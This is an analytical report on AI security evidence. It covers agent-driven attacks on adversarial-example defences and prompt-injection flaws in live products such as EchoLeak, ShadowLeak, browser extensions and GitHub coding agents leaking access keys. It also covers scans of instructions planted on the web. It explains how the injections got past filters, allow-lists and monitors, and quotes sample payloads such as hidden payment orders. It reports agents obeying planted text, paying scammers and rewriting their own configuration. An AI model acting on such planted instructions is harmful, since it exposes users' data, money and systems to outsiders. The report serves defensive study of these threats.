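*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured a related gap between exercises and practice, using AI agents as the attackers. It contains 75 published defences of image classifiers against adversarial examples. Of these, 24 came from a self-study course, whose creators had rewritten them to be easy to analyse. The other 51 were the code that researchers had released with their papers, or other people's versions of it. For each defence, the agent received the code and 1,000 images, and succeeded if its changes to the images cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original level.

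With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the defences in research code. The 13% figure is slightly uncertain because the paper gives the count as 6 of 51 in one place and 9 of 51 in another, but the gap is wide either way. Carlini and colleagues added results for newer models when they presented the work at a conference in July 2025.

| Attacking agent | Course exercises broken | Research code broken |
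|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real defences. A comparison on the exercises alone would have missed most of the improvement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the exercises but better on the research code.

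Much of the difficulty came from old and untidy code and had little to do with how good the defences were. In the first round of tests, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Such code can delay an attacker, but it will delay a better programmer much less. The gap between exercises and real code has already narrowed. *Claudini* reports that AI agents have since devised white-box attack methods against language models that outperform existing ones.

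The benchmark is only an indirect guide to attacks on hosted products. Carlini and colleagues warn that research code does not represent production code, which is usually much larger but better documented. The agent also had the defence's complete code, which a customer of a hosted model would not have. For hosted products too, a benchmark of short, clean tasks can misrepresent an attacker's ability on messy ones, and the size of the error differs between attackers.

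### The dispute over what these attacks are worth

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who work at Cisco, argue that researchers who test models' hacking skills mistake a hazard for a risk. Assessing risk involves identifying a hazard and estimating how often it will cause an event and how severe the consequences will be. A benchmark identifies the hazard and provides some of the information needed to estimate frequency. That estimate also depends on whether criminals would adopt the technique, which they are more likely to do if it saves money, reaches more victims, takes little expertise or gets past existing defences.

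Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing as one example. Several studies had shown that language models could write effective phishing emails, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group that tracks phishing recorded a sudden drop that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a company that gave away web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the difficulty of writing emails was probably not what had limited phishing.

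They also point to the history of adversarial examples. The 2013 paper by Szegedy's group has more than 18,000 citations, but they know of no documented case of a malicious attacker using a gradient-based adversarial example to cause harm in a production system.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda are right about what benchmarks leave out, and their point applies equally to attack success rates. Their historical evidence is less conclusive. The number of reported phishing attacks does not show how many succeeded or how much the victims lost, and they accept that criminals may be adopting the tools gradually. Adversarial examples may also go undocumented because victims fail to recognise them.

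Schwinn and colleagues instead argue that researchers cannot reliably tell whether language models are becoming more robust. People disagree about what counts as a harmful answer, and benchmarks use one score for unrelated problems such as copyright violations and dangerous advice. Providers change hosted models without explaining how. Rando and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions, also in 2025, in a paper with detailed case studies of jailbreaks and other attacks.

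Schwinn and colleagues propose simpler tests on open-weight models. For example, a researcher could train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a certain input, and then see whether an attack extracts the key. Success would be unambiguous, and other researchers could repeat the test. Schwinn and colleagues also suggest that companies offer researchers access to model versions that stay fixed for a guaranteed period.

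Vague definitions are a serious problem in tests of whether a model gives forbidden answers, but less so in tests of agents, because a program can check an agent's actions. Developers can also measure progress against particular attacks, as Google did when it tried its old attacks on a newer Gemini. Google then developed new attacks that worked far better than the old ones, so measuring progress against attacks that nobody has tried yet is harder.

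The proposed remedy also has a drawback, which Schwinn and colleagues discuss. Simplified tests leave out the input filters, output filters and account monitoring that real attackers have to get past in addition to the model. Image classifiers that resisted tiny changes to pixels could still fail when somebody altered the colours. Similarly, a defence that did well on the secret-key test might fail against an attack the test didn't include. Simplified tests are therefore better suited to comparing attack methods than to estimating the danger to a product's users.

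Security engineers have long had reason to study worst cases that nobody has yet seen, because attackers choose their inputs deliberately. A system that behaves well on average can still fail whenever someone wants it to. Kerckhoffs's principle, from cryptography, holds that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows how it works. A defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is out, so by this standard it is fair to give testers more access than most criminals have.

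*Adaptive Adversaries* provides some support. In a benchmark of 21 scenarios, an AI attacker succeeded 0% to 1% of the time when only its first attempt counted, and 8.3% to 19.0% when it had 15 rounds and could learn from each reply. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. Attacks succeeded at broadly similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but the two models had very different weaknesses. A buyer might reasonably treat them as equally safe, even though an attacker who knew which one a company used could target that model's specific weaknesses.

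However, the defending model in that benchmark had no memory of earlier rounds, whereas a real provider keeps logs. The attacker also saw every reply, which not every real attacker can. Worst-case tests are also a poor guide to what a company should fix first. With enough attempts, entrants in the 2025 competition broke every model in every scenario, so a record of which scenarios failed can't be used to rank them.

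Attackers' freedom to choose where to strike also supports the sceptics. Instead of looking for a model's weakest point, an attacker can ignore the model and trick an employee, just as a vandal can knock over a stop sign instead of altering it to fool a car's vision system. Grosse and colleagues argue that people will attack only if they expect to gain more than they spend. A laboratory attack becomes a practical threat when it costs less than other ways of reaching the same goal, or achieves something they can't.

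Subtle adversarial pictures seldom met that condition, because cropping the video or wearing a mask was easier. Agents could be different, since a hijacked assistant can search private messages and send them out without anyone deceiving its user. Google's testers spent $10 or less on a reusable piece of planted text, while tricking hundreds of people individually would normally cost far more. But the testers worked without the public product's safeguards, and getting past those could cost an attacker much more.

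## Weaknesses researchers found in live products

Researchers also attack finished products with the safeguards running, but their reports seldom include an attack success rate. Typically, a researcher finds one attack that works, demonstrates it on their own account and tells the vendor. This shows that the product was vulnerable at the time, but not how often the attack would have worked on other users or whether any criminal tried it.

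A finished application can be more or less secure than its model. Anthropic's browser safeguards stopped nearly all the test attacks that would have hijacked Opus 4.8 without them. But developers also connect the model to mailboxes, passwords and other programs, and any of those connections may contain an ordinary software bug that safety training would not fix.

### Three conditions for harm

To do harm through someone else's agent, an attacker usually needs the agent to read content the attacker can influence, have access to something valuable, and be able to act or send data out. Willison's "lethal trifecta" describes these three conditions for data theft.

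Removing any one of the three conditions stops the attack. If an email assistant reads only messages from colleagues, a stranger cannot plant an instruction in it, although a criminal who has taken over a colleague's account still could. If it reads strangers' messages but sees nothing else, an attacker who hijacks it has nothing to steal. If it can search the whole mailbox but cannot send mail, open web addresses or display outside pictures and links, the attacker cannot get the data out. Each restriction also makes the assistant less useful, and a salesperson, for example, would have little use for one that ignored strangers.

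Meta has turned the idea into a "rule of two", which Fogel cited in the talk Poireault reported. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of the three properties in any session where no human approves its actions. The rule does not cover every kind of harm. A model that scores CVs for a recruiter may hold no secrets and have no outside connection, but a line hidden in one CV can still spoil the shortlist the recruiter acts on.

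It can also be hard to tell whether a product has a way to send data out. Developers often use allow-lists, which name the commands or destinations an agent may use without asking. Fogel said these lists made some attacks easier because they already approved everything the hijacked agent needed. This happened in several of the products described below.

### The first demonstrations

*Not what you've signed up for* (2023), by Kai Greshake and co-authors, demonstrated indirect prompt injection on live products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, and on test applications the team had built on GPT-4. In one experiment with the team's own search assistant, an instruction planted in the middle of a full Wikipedia article led the model to fetch a second set of instructions from elsewhere. The attacker needed to control only a small part of what the model first read.

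Later in 2023, Yi Liu and co-authors tried prompt injection on 36 live applications and found 31 of them susceptible. The attacker was a user typing into the application, who could mainly gain the developer's system prompt and free use of a model the developer was paying for. This result is good evidence that early applications could not stop users from using them for other purposes, but it does not show that an outsider could have taken customers' data from 31 products.

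In February 2024, a researcher found that a phishing email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot search the recipient's inbox and hide what it found inside a link. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), the data leaked only if the user clicked the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July. Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in its Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links, so even a successful injection could not leak data through them.

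### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the research team of the company Aim Security told Microsoft about another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's emails, files and chats. This one needed no click. Aim named it EchoLeak, and its entry in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711. (CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and security teams use the numbers to keep track of what they have to repair.)

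The attacker was an outsider who had no access to Copilot and could only send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, its search would retrieve the attacker's email along with genuine documents. Instructions planted in the email would then make Copilot include sensitive information in its reply, in a form that caused the employee's browser to send it to the attacker.

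Ravia (2025) gives Aim's own account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* and stresses that the attack did not rely on any specific behaviour by the victim. This is nearly true, but the employee did have to use Copilot, and the search had to retrieve the email. Aim wrote the email to match questions on many subjects and showed that Copilot retrieved it for various topics, but Ravia gives no success rate. Willison (2025), in a blog note with the same title, recognised the lethal trifecta in EchoLeak and called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

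*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study that relies heavily on Aim's account, describes how one protection after another failed. Microsoft's classifier was meant to catch injections before they reached the model, but it missed the email, which looked like an ordinary request to its human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's replies but did not recognise every form a link can take. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch outside content on request. Copilot would normally have cited the email as a source, which might have alerted the employee, but the planted text stopped it from doing so.

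Only the classifier was meant to keep the model from being misled. The link filter and the list of approved addresses were conventional web security, and if either had worked, the data would not have left by this route, even with the model fooled by the email. A benchmark score for the underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-4, would not have revealed the gaps in those two defenses.

An attacker could have obtained anything in Copilot's context at that moment, including the conversation and any emails, files or chats the search had returned. This is less than the employee could open, but Copilot was instructed to provide the most sensitive item available.

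Microsoft began repairs in the spring and finished them in May, about four months after Aim's report. The fix was made on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim publicly disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts, which removes the untrusted content but also loses some useful answers.

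Nobody has identified a victim. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported Microsoft's statement that no one had exploited the flaw, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Three days after the disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. These findings are probably not independent, since Microsoft had the logs. Its statement is somewhat credible because the stolen data would have passed through one of its own services. Victims would have had little to report, since at most they would have seen what looked like a broken picture or link.

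The severity scores for EchoLeak are less informative than they seem. Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both agreed that the attack was easy and could expose a lot of data, but Microsoft also counted effects beyond the flawed component and a slight risk of altered data. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in another vulnerability database, includes an automated forecast from November 2026 that puts the chance of exploitation at about 7%, although Microsoft had fixed the only copy of the service 18 months earlier. Such forecasts make more sense for software that customers install, because some customers are always running old versions.

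A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The outsider again sent one email with hidden instructions, and the user only had to ask for research that involved the inbox. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that OpenAI's servers sent out the stolen data, so the victim's employer might have found no trace in its own monitoring. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no public evidence of victims, but that is less reassuring than it would be for an attack that leaves traces on the victim's network.

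### Browser assistants and memory in July 2026

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in about ten days of July 2026. One team, at Manifold Security, found that another browser extension could forge a click to make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, start one of nine built-in tasks. Three of those tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar.

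This attack needs more access than EchoLeak did. The victim must already have installed a malicious extension, or one that a criminal has taken over, with permission to run code on Claude's website. In the default mode, the user must also approve the task. If the user has switched on "Act without asking", the task runs without approval, and Manifold rates the severity 9.6 instead of 7.7. The attacker cannot choose the wording of the task. The published demonstration starts a reading task but does not show how the attacker would obtain what was read.

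Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, then closed it, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem under an earlier flaw called ClaudeBleed. That flaw, which the security company LayerX found in April, let an extension with no special permissions give Claude any instruction. Anthropic had responded by restricting outside callers to the nine tasks, which was a real improvement. But when The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the current version of the Claude extension in July, the forged click still worked. As of 14 July, Anthropic had not released a patch or publicly responded to Manifold's findings, and the flaw had no CVE. The report did not mention any victims.

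The flaw was the same whether the extension ran Opus, Sonnet or Fable. That month, Anthropic reported a zero success rate for browser attacks on a safeguarded Opus 5. The two results are compatible because Anthropic tested whether text on a web page could mislead the model, while Manifold's attack gave Claude an approved task through an approved channel and didn't need to mislead it. Anthropic's result therefore covers only one way of hijacking a browser agent.

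Later work found similar weaknesses in other companies' browsers. At the Black Hat security conference in 2026, Zenity took control of five AI browser products, including Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas. Notebookcheck reported that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough, and that the victim did not have to click anything. Zenity must either have used attacks that Anthropic's browser test lacked or have faced a different model or set of safeguards. In September, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) described an attack that, like Manifold's, assumes a hostile extension in the victim's browser. Some demonstrations of the attack reached files and sensors.

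Researchers at the University of Washington studied seven AI browsers and found that four had designs that could let attackers bypass the same-origin policy, the rule that keeps one website from reading another's data. They demonstrated a working attack on only one of the four.

The most serious outcome involved Claude Dispatch, which lets users send work from a phone or browser to an agent on their computer. In *ThisBash Escape* (November 2026), Weizman showed that an extension able to control Claude's website could use Dispatch to run code on the user's machine or another signed in to the same account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch. Weizman, whose employer has a commercial interest in the problem, argues that other Claude features share the design.

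Many personal agents save notes about their user and read them again in later sessions, so a single planted message can keep influencing the agent long after the user has closed it. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (July 2026) studies attacks that plant such a note without the user noticing. The attacker gets one message and cannot revise it. The targets were OpenClaw, a personal agent, and agents built with Anthropic's development kit. The benchmark used real software in realistic settings but did not attack anyone's live account, so its evidence falls between a laboratory result and a product disclosure.

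Planted memories also weaken the rule of two. An agent might read a stranger's web page on Monday with no access to private data, then work on the user's accounts on Tuesday without reading anything from outside. Each session has only two of the properties, but a note saved on Monday brings the stranger's instruction into Tuesday's work. To apply the rule, a developer would have to treat a saved note as untrusted if the agent had read anything untrusted before writing it.

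### Coding assistants

Coding agents often meet all three conditions by design. They read text from strangers, hold passwords and access keys, and can run commands. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published an attack on three coding agents that run on GitHub, the site where many programmers store and discuss code. An outsider wrote instructions into a comment, a bug report or the title of a proposed change. The agent followed the instructions, collected the project's access keys and posted the keys on GitHub, where the outsider could read them.

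The table draws on SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and Guan's post, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026).

| Agent | What the victim had to do | Bounty | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Nothing | $100 | Blocked one command and added warnings to the documentation |
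| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Nothing | $1,337 | Added warnings to the system prompt |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Assign the outsider's bug report to the agent | $500 | Called it a known limitation and said it was exploring restrictions |

The attack requires a project to make its keys available to an agent that outsiders can trigger. GitHub's default settings withhold keys when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of the project, but some projects override that, and nobody has counted how many. The accounts include no named project that lost its keys this way.

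GitHub had protected its agent most heavily. It filtered keys out of the agent's working environment, scanned its output for secrets and restricted its network connections. Guan got past all three. The network restriction could not have helped much, because an agent that works on GitHub must be able to send data to GitHub.

The fixes were narrow. Guan points out that blocking one command leaves others that do the same job, and recommends giving each agent only the tools and keys its task requires. Anthropic replied that the reviewing tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That is a fair warning to people who run the tool on trusted code, but it is less helpful to a project that wants to review changes from strangers, which is when an automatic security review would be most useful.

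Claude Code, Anthropic's main coding tool, also had a flaw caused by an approved destination. The tool could visit any page on a popular site for sharing AI models without asking permission, including pages an attacker controlled. *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as medium severity. An attacker first had to get text into the agent's context. The agent could then leak data through the site. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software.

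Worse flaws were reported in other coding tools that summer. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a security vendor's round-up, lists two flaws in the Cursor editor, with severity scores of 9.8, that let an attacker run code without a click, and a third that required a click. It also describes hidden text on a web page that made Amazon's Kiro rewrite its own configuration and start a server belonging to the attacker. Fogel had warned of much the same problem in June, describing agents whose output changed the limits meant to contain them.

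### Which flaws get a public record

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reported that the three companies, including Microsoft as GitHub's owner, had paid for Guan's findings without publishing an advisory or assigning a CVE. Guan's post and SecurityWeek's coverage are consistent with this, since both describe bounties and partial fixes and neither mentions an advisory.

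Google did publish an advisory about the same product nine days after Guan's post. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity of 10.0 and covers both Gemini CLI and its GitHub version. A CVE number followed two months later. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), the entry in the main catalogue, credits Elad Meged and Devansh Batham, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) describes an attack through a malicious settings file instead of a planted comment. Nothing in these records ties the flaw to Guan's finding. The Next Web's report therefore appears to be right about Guan's three flaws, but it would be wrong to conclude that Google and Anthropic never publish flaws in their coding agents.

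CVE numbers were designed for software that customers install and must update themselves, so they suit Gemini CLI and Claude Code. A provider can fix a hosted service for everyone at once and may see no reason to announce it, but Microsoft announces such fixes anyway. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* says that the company has already fixed the flaw, that users don't need to do anything, and that the CVE number was issued only for transparency. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* uses the same wording for another Copilot flaw.

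Guan's findings show where this convention fails. The agents run on GitHub's machines, but each project chooses which version to use and can stay on an old one indefinitely. Users on old versions most need a public notice, but The Next Web points out that without a number, the scanners companies use to find outdated software will not flag those versions.

Comparing vendors by CVE count therefore measures their openness as well as their security. Microsoft's two Copilot entries from 2026 make it look worse than a company that fixes similar flaws without announcing them. What counts as one entry also varies. Aim reported several attack chains against Copilot, and EchoLeak has one CVE number. Guan's single method worked on three products and apparently has no CVE, while the Gemini flaw that Meged and Batham reported has both an advisory and a CVE, so a careless count would include it twice.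 Weighting flaws by severity does not make the comparison reliable, because INCIBE lists that same Gemini flaw at 10.0 under the newer version of the scoring system and 7.8 under the older one.

Bug bounties give some idea of how many weaknesses are never made public. In the first year of its AI bounty, Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products, and about one in six led a product team to make a change. That is at least 23 changes at one company by the end of 2024, when its AI products could do far less than they can now. It is unclear from the total how many of the changes concerned prompt injection or how serious the flaws were.

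Providers fix some flaws without disclosing them, so the number of known flaws is too low. That number doesn't necessarily understate harm, because it doesn't measure how often flaws were exploited. EchoLeak counts as a critical flaw although it has no known victim, and if a criminal exploited a flaw before the provider silently fixed it, the attack would not appear in any flaw database. Measuring how often people were harmed requires evidence from victims, investigators and the providers' own logs.

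## Instructions planted on the public web

An attacker who uses indirect prompt injection has to leave the instruction somewhere an agent will read it. If the instruction is on a public web page, researchers can find it without a victim's report or a provider's logs. Several teams searched for such instructions in 2026. They could count the instructions and see what agents were being told to do, but they could not measure how much harm had resulted.

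### A search of 1.2 billion pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed count. The team searched about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They checked every page for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, compiled from earlier research and reported attacks.

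Tutorials and news stories about prompt injection contain the same phrases as planted instructions. The team therefore grouped similar matches and checked them largely by hand to see whether the text gave an order to an AI system or only discussed such orders. They rejected 57% of the matches from Common Crawl and kept 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

The team also queried Censys and Shodan, search engines that index internet-connected servers, including those that no web page links to. This brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. Only the Common Crawl results measure how common planted instructions are, because the team searched the other two services only for pages that contained the phrases.

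The instructions are very repetitive. The team sorted them into 363 templates, and 54 of these cover 95% of the instructions. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, tells the model to return random numbers. Another tells it to repeat a fixed piece of text indefinitely, and appears about once on each of 1,018 hosts, half of all those in the study. It seems more likely that one program or operator placed these copies than that a thousand people did so separately, so there are probably fewer people involved than hosts.

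### Who plants instructions, and why

Site operators had placed 80.6% of the instructions from Common Crawl on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material people had posted on someone else's platform, such as job adverts and marketplace listings. Guan's attack on coding agents relied on a stranger's comment on a trusted site, but the team found only 220 instructions, on 127 pages, in comments, forum posts and similar places.

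The table shows what the instructions in the full collection seem to be for. Some serve more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by asking for nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal details or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose a visitor as an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
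| Steal data | 13 | 10 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |

Much of the disruption that Khodayari and colleagues classify as offensive looks like self-defence. A site operator who tells AI visitors to output random numbers gains little except perhaps fewer scrapers, the programs that copy pages in bulk. In one instruction in the collection, the writer asks for random numbers and then declares that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. The researchers themselves see the conflict between content owners and automated data collection as the main setting for these instructions.

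Some employers hide an instruction in a job advert for AI assistants to open the application with a telltale phrase, which exposes candidates who let software apply for them. Applicants also plant instructions for employers' AI tools, and 48 instructions promote a job candidate.

Instructions with plainly criminal aims are rare. The 13 attempts to steal data, such as system prompts or access keys, appeared on ten pages, or at most one page in 120 million. Another 157 instructions told the model to run commands, some of which would delete files or a database.

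About 87% of the instructions were invisible to a person viewing the page. Most of these were in places that a browser never displays, such as HTTP headers (information that a server sends before the page) and programmers' comments. Others were in tiny text or text the same colour as the background. Hiding an instruction is weak evidence of bad intent, because an owner who wants to address only machines has no reason to show the instruction to people.

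Many of the instructions had been online for a long time. The team looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with an archived copy, 93% already carried an instruction three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. These figures leave out instructions removed before October 2025, so they overstate how long a typical one lasts. When the team revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions in the pages' HTML elements were gone, some because a listing had closed.

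### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different instructions, chosen at random, by having 13 models summarise a page that contained each one. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and the researchers checked every reply by hand.

Models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. Among models with downloadable weights, the rate was 4.2% for small models, 0.6% for medium ones and 1.2% for large ones. The rate for the two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, was 0.6%. The test didn't include Claude or Gemini, so the closed-model rate is a poor guide to hosted models in general.

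| Format of the page | Model followed the instruction | Model gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The low rates for HTML and raw responses are partly due to failed runs. Text in these formats can be too long for a model to take in at once, and a model that produces no answer can't obey a planted instruction. But failures explain only a little of the gap, since leaving out the failed runs would raise the rate to about 1.4% for HTML and about 0.3% for raw responses. The researchers also suggest that the model can see from the code that somebody hid the text, whereas in plain text the instruction looks like part of the article.

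Small models obeyed in 8% of their plain-text runs, the highest rate in the study, and the other groups obeyed in 2.4% to 3.4% of theirs. The closed models obeyed in only five of their 800 runs, and all five must have been among their 200 plain-text runs, because four would give a rate of only 2%. A developer who strips pages down to text before sending them to a closed model should therefore expect a rate nearer 2.5% than 0.6%, at least for instructions like these. Even 2.5% may be too low, because stripping a page also removes its headers and comments, so some of the 100 instructions probably never reached the model as plain text.

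The closed models pointed out the planted instruction in 25.1% of runs, and the small models did so in 4.8%. In six runs, a model identified the instruction but still obeyed it.

Summarising a page is also very different from running an agent. The models in this test had no tools, so the worst result was a bad summary. An agent might ignore an irrelevant request for random numbers, yet follow an instruction that looks like the next step in its task. Permission limits or confirmations might also prevent any damage. Khodayari and colleagues accept that success rates in longer tasks could be higher or lower than the ones they measured.

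Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a test based on a web page the security company had found. The page posed as documentation for a code library and contained hidden text telling agents to buy a $3 licence to clear an error. Zscaler's researchers built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in an isolated environment with no real money at risk. The agent paid when it ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro or either of two Llama models.

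The 15% figure (four of 26 models) is a share of models tested on one page, while the summarising test measured a share of runs across many pages, so the two aren't comparable. The page offered human visitors the same licence, so the agents fell for a scam that might also have fooled a programmer. Requiring users to approve each payment would have given them a chance to stop it. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page asked for, so those payments aren't evidence that any agent paid.

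Zscaler's other test used a fake site for DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the site described it as the official one. No model treated the fake as official when it also had the real site for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 did so when the fake appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when the fake was its only source. An agent's other sources can therefore matter as much as which model it uses.

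### Google's repeated scan

Google published a scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its staff searched monthly releases of two to three billion pages for well-known injection phrases. They then used Gemini to assess the intent of each match and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results.

Google found many pranks, such as hidden instructions for AI systems to change their tone. Some site owners gave guidance on what a summary should include, and others tried to get AI systems to recommend their business. Some wanted to keep AI systems away, and one sent them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of instructions were meant to steal data, and several sites contained instructions for agents to delete all the files on the user's computer.

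Even the malicious instructions were crude. Most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google found no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. Khodayari and colleagues similarly found only 13 attempts at data theft.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the rise could have been from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Common Crawl also doesn't collect exactly the same pages every month, so part of the increase could come from changes in the sample.

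According to Google, the attacks have been unsophisticated because attackers used to regard indirect injection as exotic and difficult, and because the systems they hijacked often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. Google expects more and better attacks because agents can now do more, which makes them more valuable targets, and because criminals are using their own agents to cut costs. The growing value of the targets is probably the more important change, since hiding an instruction on one's own website has never taken much money or effort.

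### What security companies reported

Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint and Check Point also reported on planted instructions in 2026, and all three sell protection against them. Such companies can see customer traffic that academics can't, but they choose which cases to publish and benefit if customers are worried.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March by Palo Alto Networks' research team, describes a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page instructed AI ad checkers to approve it. Whoever wrote the text was protecting a scam, so it is much better evidence of criminal interest than a joke on a personal site. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad checker.

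The most common aims in Unit 42's detections were producing irrelevant output (28.6%), destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content checks (9.5%). Unit 42 doesn't give the total number of detections, so these percentages can't show how common any aim is on the web. It also rates severity by the action requested, because it has little evidence of which instructions succeed. It therefore rates a hidden instruction to delete an AI system's database "critical", although Google considered a similar instruction to delete files unlikely to work.

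The company's sample also had a much larger share of visible instructions than the academic one. Unit 42 found that 37.8% of its instructions were visible, while Khodayari and colleagues found that under 2% were, among those whose visibility they could determine. Neither figure is a safe estimate for the whole web.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten cases that Forcepoint found on live sites. Sewani treats them all as attacks, but several read more like protests, jokes or self-promotion. One tells AI systems that the copyright owner forbids them to answer and instructs them to write a poem about corn. Another asks them to credit the site's author and keep mentioning cows. A third asks for a secret key but also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so the page may be a puzzle.

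A fourth case is harder to dismiss because it contains exact directions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 had listed the same site a month earlier. Unit 42's report also includes a site designed to make agents buy running shoes, and Zscaler linked that site to the payment scam it described. Adding up the companies' cases would count both sites twice.

Sewani argues that shared wording across sites suggests organised tools, but simple copying would explain it equally well. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Zscaler found stronger evidence of organisation in ten code projects under one GitHub account, each linked to a website with hidden instructions for agents.

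Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) says that detections of longer malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May, to nearly 1% of the prompts the company observed. Check Point infers that indirect injection is growing, because attacks hidden in documents and web pages tend to be longer than those a user types. It calls indirect injection an operational threat in a summary that also advertises its products. But prompt length doesn't show who wrote a prompt, and a change in customers or in the detector could also have caused some of the rise.

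### Decoys

Decoys can provide some of the evidence missing from a web scan, which can't show whether any agent obeyed an instruction or what attackers do when they find a vulnerable AI system. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes a network of fake AI services, including model servers, gateways and agents, across several cloud providers and regions. Attackers found them almost immediately. They tried to exploit some software flaws within a day of the flaws' publication and took over exposed models to run their own work at someone else's expense. In one case, they used a hijacked model to direct a hacking agent at a live website.

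01net's *New research exposes how threat actors are hijacking AI infrastructure* reports thousands of attack attempts. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* compares the theft of computing power to cryptomining, in which criminals use other people's machines to generate cryptocurrency.

The attacks Zenity Labs describes targeted exposed servers and did not involve planted web text. A decoy that waits for attackers to contact it will not encounter instructions on web pages unless its operators also have it browse the web. The results show that attackers will use ordinary software flaws when they are available, but a network of exposed servers would naturally attract people looking for such flaws.

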